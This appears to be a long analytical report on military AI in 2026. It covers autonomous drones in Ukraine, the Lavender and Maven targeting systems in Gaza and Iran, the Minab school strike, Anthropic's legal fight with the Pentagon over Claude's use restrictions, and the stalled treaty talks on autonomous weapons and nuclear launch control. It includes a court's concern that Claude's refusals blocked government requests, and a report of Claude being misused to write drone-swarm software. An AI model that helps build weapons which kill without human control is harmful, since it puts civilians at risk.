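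Armies can copy a method that nobody has defended. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a Russian group from using its model Claude to write software for a fully autonomous swarm of exploding drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). In August, Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). Russia may have learned from Ukraine's tests, but there is no evidence that either side followed the other. Jamming and cheap computers gave both the same reasons to try autonomy. Mako adds that governments may change their doctrine and buy new weapons in response to a disputed report, long before anyone settles the facts.

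Secrecy also makes condemnation harder. A drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators depend on finding useful wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, they could read the code only because it wasn't encrypted, and a more careful developer could easily encrypt it. Secrecy also gives governments less time to object. By the time the Bakhmut test became public, two years after it took place, Ukrainian officials were already discussing looser rules.

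A first use can also shock people into banning a weapon, but these attacks did not look new. Soldiers at Ypres saw a cloud of chlorine, and doctors saw radiation sickness after Hiroshima. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as a piloted one, and drones and missiles have killed thousands of civilians in this war. Kallenborn said in 2021 that no press release would announce the first use, because a Kargu-2 flying autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

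Crossing the threshold causes even less shock because armies approach it gradually. Anyone who objects to the Zaporizhzhia drone has to explain why software may steer a drone into a truck that a pilot has chosen, but may not choose a tank when an operator has chosen only the location, a gas station. There may be a good answer, but it requires some explanation, which the rule "no gas" did not. An army that moves from one arrangement to the next also never has to announce that it has crossed a line.

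Campaigners have nevertheless cited the deaths to argue for a treaty. In November 2026, shortly before states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one, Castellanos-Jankiewicz gave both Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia as reasons to do so. He hedged on whether Bakhmut was the first such attack but presented the killings as fact, though the evidence for them was still Kokhanovskyy's account.

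## AI that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States acknowledge using AI to help their forces choose what to bomb. Israel has used it in Gaza, and the United States in the campaign against Iran that the two countries began on 28 February 2026. Both governments say people make the final decision. No government has admitted letting a drone choose its own human targets.

### From data to a target list

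A targeting support system searches for patterns in satellite images, drone video, phone records and intercepted messages, which amount to more data than analysts could review themselves. It may look for the shape of a missile launcher in images, or score people by comparing their calls, contacts and movements with those of known militants. Officers decide how high a person's score must be to put them on the list of proposed targets, and a lower threshold produces a longer list with more mistakes.

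Analysts are then supposed to check each entry against other intelligence and find out who else is nearby. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, weighs the target's value against the number of civilians likely to die, and approves or rejects the strike. Afterwards, new images go into the system, which may propose the same site again.

Formal approval comes near the end of this process, after whoever set the threshold has already decided how many innocent people the analysts will have to remove from the list. Suppose a program examines a million people, 20,000 of whom are fighters. If it finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else, its list will contain 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people. The program would be about 99% accurate overall, but more than a third of the people on its list would not be fighters.

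### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known account of such a list is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call published in April 2024. It describes a program, Lavender, that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to Progressive Hub, the sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience with AI targeting.

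The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One said he was often just a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male (Longreads, 2024). At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch women marked by mistake but not male civilians.

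About 10% of the people Lavender marked were marked by mistake, according to the same sources. That would be some 3,700 people, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Nordot reports that, according to the sources, officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians to hit a low-ranking Hamas member, and as many as 100 to hit a commander. People set those limits, and a more accurate program would not have changed them.

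Two other systems reportedly worked alongside Lavender. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings instead of people, and can produce dozens of these targets in a day, according to Common Dreams. According to The Conversation, a program called Where's Daddy? tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families. If this is right, the army located people on Lavender's list in a way that made civilian deaths more likely.

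The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the Israeli army confirmed its intelligence officers use AI in Gaza but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Global Player reports that Israel denies several other parts of the investigation. The investigation's six sources, all officers with direct experience, are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the software or the records of who approved what. But six such sources are better evidence than the single source for the drone test near Bakhmut, and they described their own conduct unfavourably.

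The army and +972's sources both say that an officer approved every target, but they disagree about how much scrutiny that approval involved. One source said that officers treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision".

At least one senior Israeli officer had seen human approval of targets as an obstacle. *The Human–Machine Team*, a book about AI in war whose pseudonymous author turned out to head an important Israeli intelligence unit, describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book sets out a vision and does not prove that the army adopted it, but it shows that faster approval was part of the appeal of such systems to someone in a position to build one.

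### The campaign against Iran

American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target, since many analysts work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war.

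In a video released on 11 March, Cooper said that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not identify the tools, but DefenseScoop notes that the military has reportedly been using the Maven Smart System, a platform built on Project Maven that combines many kinds of intelligence. At a Pentagon briefing in April, Cooper said he had met teams who used AI "every single day", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express.

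Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, according to a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review carried. This is official confirmation that software helps decide what analysts look at. Hawkins did not say how often analysts reject what the software finds, which would be a better measure of human control.

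### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children. President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran.

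The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress demanded that it release the results, which were still secret (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

Most of what is publicly known about AI's part in the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased review. It reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, repeats these findings. Its headline overstates them,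 because the officials named AI as only one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

Nobody outside the government knows who reviewed the recommendation, how long they took or whether they saw newer images. It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts, working without AI and relying partly on outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. Retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can approve a target without a good way to notice that it is wrong.

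In response to an error that investigators reportedly linked to AI, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### What the two governments say

Israel and the United States justify their systems in almost the same words, but the Israeli army played down the software's importance in response to an investigation, while Cooper volunteered the information and presented AI as an American advantage. Two years after the Lavender report, the United States, an ally of Israel, was promoting a similar practice on video. This looks like normalization, although the two governments were describing different systems and Cooper did not cite Israel as a precedent.

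The American government had not publicly objected to the method in principle in 2024 either. When +972 published its findings, the Biden administration was saying that its officials were pressing Israel to be "precise" in selecting targets. Precision is a standard for results, so a government can use it to defend AI as easily as to criticise it.

A state that says a human makes the decision can adopt these tools without appearing to cross a line. Critics then have to argue about the quality of the approval, including how many seconds it took, what the officer could see and whether anyone ever rejected a target. Armies keep those details secret, and outsiders cannot tell from the explosion whether the approval was careful.

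Governments that say a person always makes the final decision also imply that a person made the one at Minab and can be held responsible for it. So far the Pentagon has not published that person's name or what they knew.

### Precision and over-reliance

Targeting software could save civilians, because it can compare far more images than a team of analysts can and does not get tired. If the error at Minab came from old satellite images, a program that checked every proposed target against the newest images might have prevented it. The division of labour Hawkins describes would also help if analysts actually used the time they gained to verify targets.

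Neither government has published the figures needed to test this. A 10% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often officers were wrong when they chose targets by hand. Armies can also use the time they save to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully, and the pace in Iran suggests that at least some of the time was used that way. American officials see Maven's main advantage as letting them select targets quickly enough to stop Iran from rebuilding its forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

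People who argue about precision often confuse it with choosing the right target. A missile is precise if it lands where someone aimed it, and by Bloomberg's account the missiles at Minab may have done that. Better guidance does not help people choose where to aim.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. It can arise in targeting because the reviewer sees the machine's answer first and has little time to check it. The reviewer can approve a target with a click but may have to explain a rejection to a superior who wants more targets. If the software is usually right, the reviewer also learns that checking is usually wasted effort.

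The evidence that this happens in war is consistent but not very strong. It consists mainly of the testimony about Lavender, the leaks about Minab, and the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which crews trusted a mistaken system. Nobody has published a comparison of reviewers with and without such software in the same campaign. A defender of the technology could reply that officers were under extreme pressure in the first weeks of the war in Gaza and might have rushed through any list of targets, even one drawn up by people.

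A human check helps most when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. An analyst who looks at the same outdated picture the software used will probably approve the same wrong building, however long the review takes. Staff matter for the same reason. According to the account Erfan relays, the Pentagon had cut its office for protecting civilians before the war, so fewer people had the job of raising doubts.

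### Claude and the Pentagon's demand

Some of the limits on military AI have come from Anthropic, a company that sells it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024, and Claude was the first advanced commercial model on their classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). Claude is a language model, so it could help with tasks from summarising intercepted messages to drafting a list of targets.

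American forces reportedly used Claude in their raid on Venezuela in January 2026. In March, a source said they were also using it for operations in Iran, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In an April 2026 order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), an appeals court wrote that the Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations". This supports the reports in general terms but does not confirm either one.

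*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

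Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The first objection is practical and would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. But Amodei had also publicly called for "bright red lines" on both subjects, so the company's position was partly moral.

The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting what elected leaders may order. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, commanders would understandably refuse, because they could not wait for a phone call during an attack. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract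 for AI services.

Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Lin traces this complaint to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. She does not name the operation, so her account does not confirm the report about Venezuela. She saw no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's performance. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

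Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain label is meant for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so it still had Claude when the bombing of Iran began on 28 February.

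### What rivals accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). How much its terms restrict the military is disputed. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater", but as the chief executive of a rival company he is not a neutral judge. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Under his January order, any company that signs a new contract must presumably accept "any lawful use", whatever safeguards it adds.

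Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed and filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had violated its constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, even though the designation treated the company as a potential saboteur. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

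On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the label under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The judges worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation and cause it to fail.

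The courts disagreed partly because they emphasised different facts. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter, monitor or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company could not sabotage an operation. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had blocked government users' requests more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A model can therefore refuse an order without anyone at the company intervening. But in the one such refusal that Lin describes, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security work. The Pentagon can also test a model before relying on it.

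On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, Director of National Intelligence under President Joe Biden. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. The case was still pending in mid-November. For now one label stands, while Lin's ruling struck down the other and Trump's wider ban. Meanwhile, the government has kept talking to Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws.

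### How much a supplier can restrain

Anthropic lost business and reputation by keeping its limits, so its commitment is more credible than a declaration that required no sacrifice. It also forced an argument about autonomous weapons to take place in public, while most military practice develops out of view.

One company's refusal is a weak restraint on the military, though. The Pentagon had another supplier the same day. The limits were also only a contract term, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, so it would have had to learn of a violation from someone else. Refusal would work better if every leading supplier held to the same limits, but a government that can blacklist the first company to object gives the others a reason not to follow.

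Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the public argument suggested. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company supported all lawful military uses except domestic mass surveillance and weapons that attack without human intervention. A system that proposes a thousand targets for officers to approve would not have breached the limit on weapons, even if each approval took 20 seconds. The company and the Pentagon fought over whether a person must make the final decision, but neither specified how much thought that decision requires.

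## What states have agreed on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months over whether a person must make the final decision to attack. Diplomats at the United Nations have argued over the same question since 2014 and still have not agreed on a binding rule. In November 2026, a few months after the first reports that autonomous drones had killed people in Ukraine, they could have started negotiating one but agreed to less. Governments have found it easier to promise that people will keep control of nuclear launch, a decision that no state is known to have given to a machine.

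### The talks before 2026

The UN talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which states later added the ban on blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The parties discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016, and a group of government experts took over in 2017.

The main positions were already clear by November 2018. Twenty-eight countries wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns for a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement to ensure "meaningful human control". Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support a new treaty in the CCW or anywhere else. Russia alone got the following year's talks cut from ten days to seven.

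In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Under the principles, states should check whether new weapons are legal, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess their risks during design and testing. The remaining principles include a warning against treating the machines as human and a promise not to hold back civilian technology.

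The principles are voluntary and prohibit nothing. They call for "human-machine interaction" rather than "human control", and this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could argue that software testing by engineers counts. Responsibility also differs from control, since an officer who launches a drone without a data link may be responsible for what it does but cannot stop it.

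The UN panel's report on Libya drew wide attention in May 2021, and the CCW held a review conference that December. The conference was an early chance for governments to respond to a reported first use, but they could not agree to begin negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The CCW expert group's July 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, according to Stop Killer Robots. In 2023 the parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

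### What the majority proposed

The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. A month later, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed turning them into a treaty within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, the CCW's name for a treaty on one type of weapon. The plan did not specify what the protocol would prohibit.

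Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). General Assembly resolutions do not bind the CCW, and two of those five countries have large AI weapons programmes and can veto decisions at the CCW talks in Geneva.

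### The review conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the day the conference opened, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The move kept out the European Union, among others, so delegates carried on in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays these details from Politico and NPR and adds that Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with some binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol.

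China and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). China may give up little by supporting one. In 2018 it proposed a definition that covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that can expand their own abilities, which would leave out almost everything armies now use. Ukraine's position is more surprising, since it was testing a drone that chooses its own targets. It may have preferred rules that would also bind Russia, and it could expect Russia to block a protocol anyway.

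*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the negotiations. Løvold writes for the newsletter of a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news agencies'. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening its main phrases were in square brackets, meaning states had not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

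On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few delegates knew what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. Overnight, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then any presumption that the result would be one. At about 2 a.m. the text still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report in 2028.

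Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions" from the CCW mandate probably matters more than losing "negotiate", although campaigners treated the change of verb as the main defeat. The new verb, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding one. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, and its members could vote if they failed to reach consensus. The CCW mandate names only "an instrument", which could turn out to be the voluntary guidelines that the United States wants, and it gives every party a veto.

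Accounts differ on how much of this was Russia's doing. Løvold blames the United States as well, and says both countries weakened the experts' report in September. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts may be true, because the United States did not want a treaty either, and could be constructive without risking one while Russia was blocking it.

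Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it pessimistically (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). One diplomat told AFP that a protocol at least remained possible and that the deadline was short (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The deadline puts little pressure on Russia or the United States, since either can still refuse in 2028. The CCW's last protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

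### Whether the first uses moved anyone

Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons were "already in use" and that states were late in regulating them, but he did not name a case in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes. Neither Løvold nor the AP and AFP reports quote any delegate naming the Bakhmut test or the Zaporizhzhia strike, although someone may have raised them in the closed sessions that took up much of the week. Mostly campaigners and journalists publicly linked the treaty to deaths in Ukraine.

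Votes at the UN suggest that the incidents changed few minds. In November 2023 the same General Assembly committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes, one more than in October 2026. Few governments doubted in 2023 that the weapons were a problem, so support had little room to grow. The 2026 resolution also went further, calling for negotiations when the 2023 one had mainly called for a report, so some governments may have become more willing to act even though the total barely changed.

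Four of the five countries that rejected a treaty in 2018 were still resisting binding rules in 2026, and the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2026 one. A change of president explains the US switch better than any event on the battlefield. In October 2026 the Pentagon also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The governments with the most advanced weapons seem to have taken the war in Ukraine more as a reason to build autonomous drones than as a reason to ban them.

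### Voluntary texts and Pentagon policy

While the CCW talks dragged on, the United States promoted a legally non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published a first version in February 2023 and a revised one that November. By the end of 2024, almost sixty states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

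States that endorse the declaration agree that their military AI should undergo legal review and realistic testing, that senior officials should oversee its riskiest uses, and that the people who use it should understand its limits well enough to avoid automation bias. States should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off, which would be hard to do with a drone that has no link to its operator. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it covers targeting support systems as well as autonomous weapons, which most proposals in Geneva do not. If states followed its measures on training and testing, these would address more of what reportedly went wrong at Minab than a ban on autonomous weapons would. But nobody checks whether states follow the declaration, and the United States was its main author.

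The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. About sixty countries, not including China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text.

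The United States and China both declined to endorse the voluntary text, which probably made other countries hesitate, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would gain from shared restraint but fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit its restraint. That fear is a good reason to be wary of a ban, but a weaker reason to refuse a text that a government can abandon whenever it likes. The refusals therefore suggest that some governments no longer wanted even the appearance of a limit.

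Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though it is often misread that way. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before deployment. Some kinds are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

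What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Officials defend this flexibility by saying that a missile defence crew and a drone pilot need different amounts of control. That is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell when someone has broken the rule. The directive is also an internal order that any administration can rewrite. Its advantage over the international texts is that American officers and contractors must follow it while it is in force.

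### Landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. States have done this twice before, including for landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines that nobody had yet negotiated. Only states that wanted a ban took full part in the talks, and they could vote if they failed to agree. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, was refused, and stayed out of the treaty.

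Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave some of them unexploded. It launched separate talks after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Both treaties forbid members to use, make, keep or transfer the weapon, but Russia, China and the United States have joined neither.

Critics of this route argue that a treaty without the main military powers binds only the states that matter least. American restraint on anti-personnel mines does not refute them, because it began years before the mine treaty existed. The United States hardly used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War and stopped exporting them in 1992. The treaty did reduce the supply of mines, because members destroyed tens of millions and many producers stopped making them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also attract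 many members, since Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for one. It would reduce supply less, because armies can build these weapons from cheap commercial computers and software.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested whether the stigma on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines will last. Russia has used large numbers of both. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership in the mine treaty, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. *Key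 Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats during 2026 of countries buying cluster munitions and of the weapons spreading.

The five governments that left the mine treaty border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia uses freely. They had kept the ban while they felt safe, which suggests that they saw landmines as unnecessary rather than unthinkable, and that such a stigma can fade within a few years when the threat grows. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but most of them face no comparable danger, so their membership is weaker evidence of a lasting stigma than it may seem.

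There are also signs that the stigma survives. The departing governments gave formal notice, waited six months and explained themselves at length. They promised to follow the general law of war, and none said that mines were harmless. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use mines again. Still, an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would again bind the countries that left to limits Russia had not accepted, and they now know that they can leave such a treaty.

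### Human control of nuclear launch

Nobody is known to have let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, so governments that rule it out are setting a limit before any first use, as the delegates at The Hague did with gas shells in 1899. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, regardless of how it used AI. That summer the United States, Britain and France jointly told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States repeated the commitment in a policy review that October.

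The word "informing" means this pledge covers more than a president giving the order. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, but if he had passed the warning on, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide. A leader can keep full control of the order and still be badly misled by software that interprets radar signals or recommends a response, just as an officer can approve a target that should not have been listed.

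The pledge does not keep AI out of these systems. In 2024 the general in charge of American nuclear forces said AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make decisions for them. As with the targets in Iran, it is unclear how much a person has to check by hand for their involvement to count.

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Six months earlier an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge, so the affirmation was a change in China's position. But it was a single sentence in each government's account of the meeting and has no legal force. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the actions that inform that decision.

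The promise of human control over nuclear weapons has been less stable in multilateral texts. The first version of the American political declaration included it, but the revised version of November 2023 left it out. It reappeared in the Seoul blueprint, which China did not endorse. In December 2024, the US Congress wrote a version of it into law, stating that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

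Russia has not made an equivalent pledge. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers say the system monitors for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders. If it detects both, officers in a deep bunker can launch rockets that transmit the firing order to the remaining missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership kept people in the bunker. Russia has said that Perimeter is still in service, and in July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in a threat to the United States.

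Even a state with an extreme fear of surprise attack therefore chose to keep people involved. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so the promise to keep people involved is easy to give and probably easy to keep in peacetime. But fear that an attack will cut off the leadership pushes them toward automation, as it did some teams in the war game by Schneider and colleagues.

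Other governments could not easily tell if a state let a machine launch its weapons. They can count missile silos by satellite, but the software that runs a nuclear command system is among any state's most closely guarded secrets. A government could show inspectors a console where an officer must turn a key, and it could then change the code after they left. No state has proposed a workable way to check. Governments could describe their launch procedures to each other, which would make cheating more awkward but would not reveal it. A ban on testing or deploying particular missiles is easier to verify.

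Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an obvious opportunity to bring Russia into the pledge when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other points of agreement as UN reform, fuel supplies and keeping international courts at a distance, a list that does not include human control of launch.

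Trump and Xi did reach a separate understanding about military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

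On its face, this goes much further than the 2024 understanding, since it covers all military decisions. But in the same interview, Bessent described it as a limit on "major military actions". A single drone attack on a gas station would fall under the first description but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It could be a reaffirmation of the nuclear pledge, a broader promise that replaces it, or a phrase that each government will interpret as it likes. That same week in Geneva, American delegates mentioned the two presidents' talks about human control but still declined to support a binding treaty.

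## Survey experiments on public support for AI weapons

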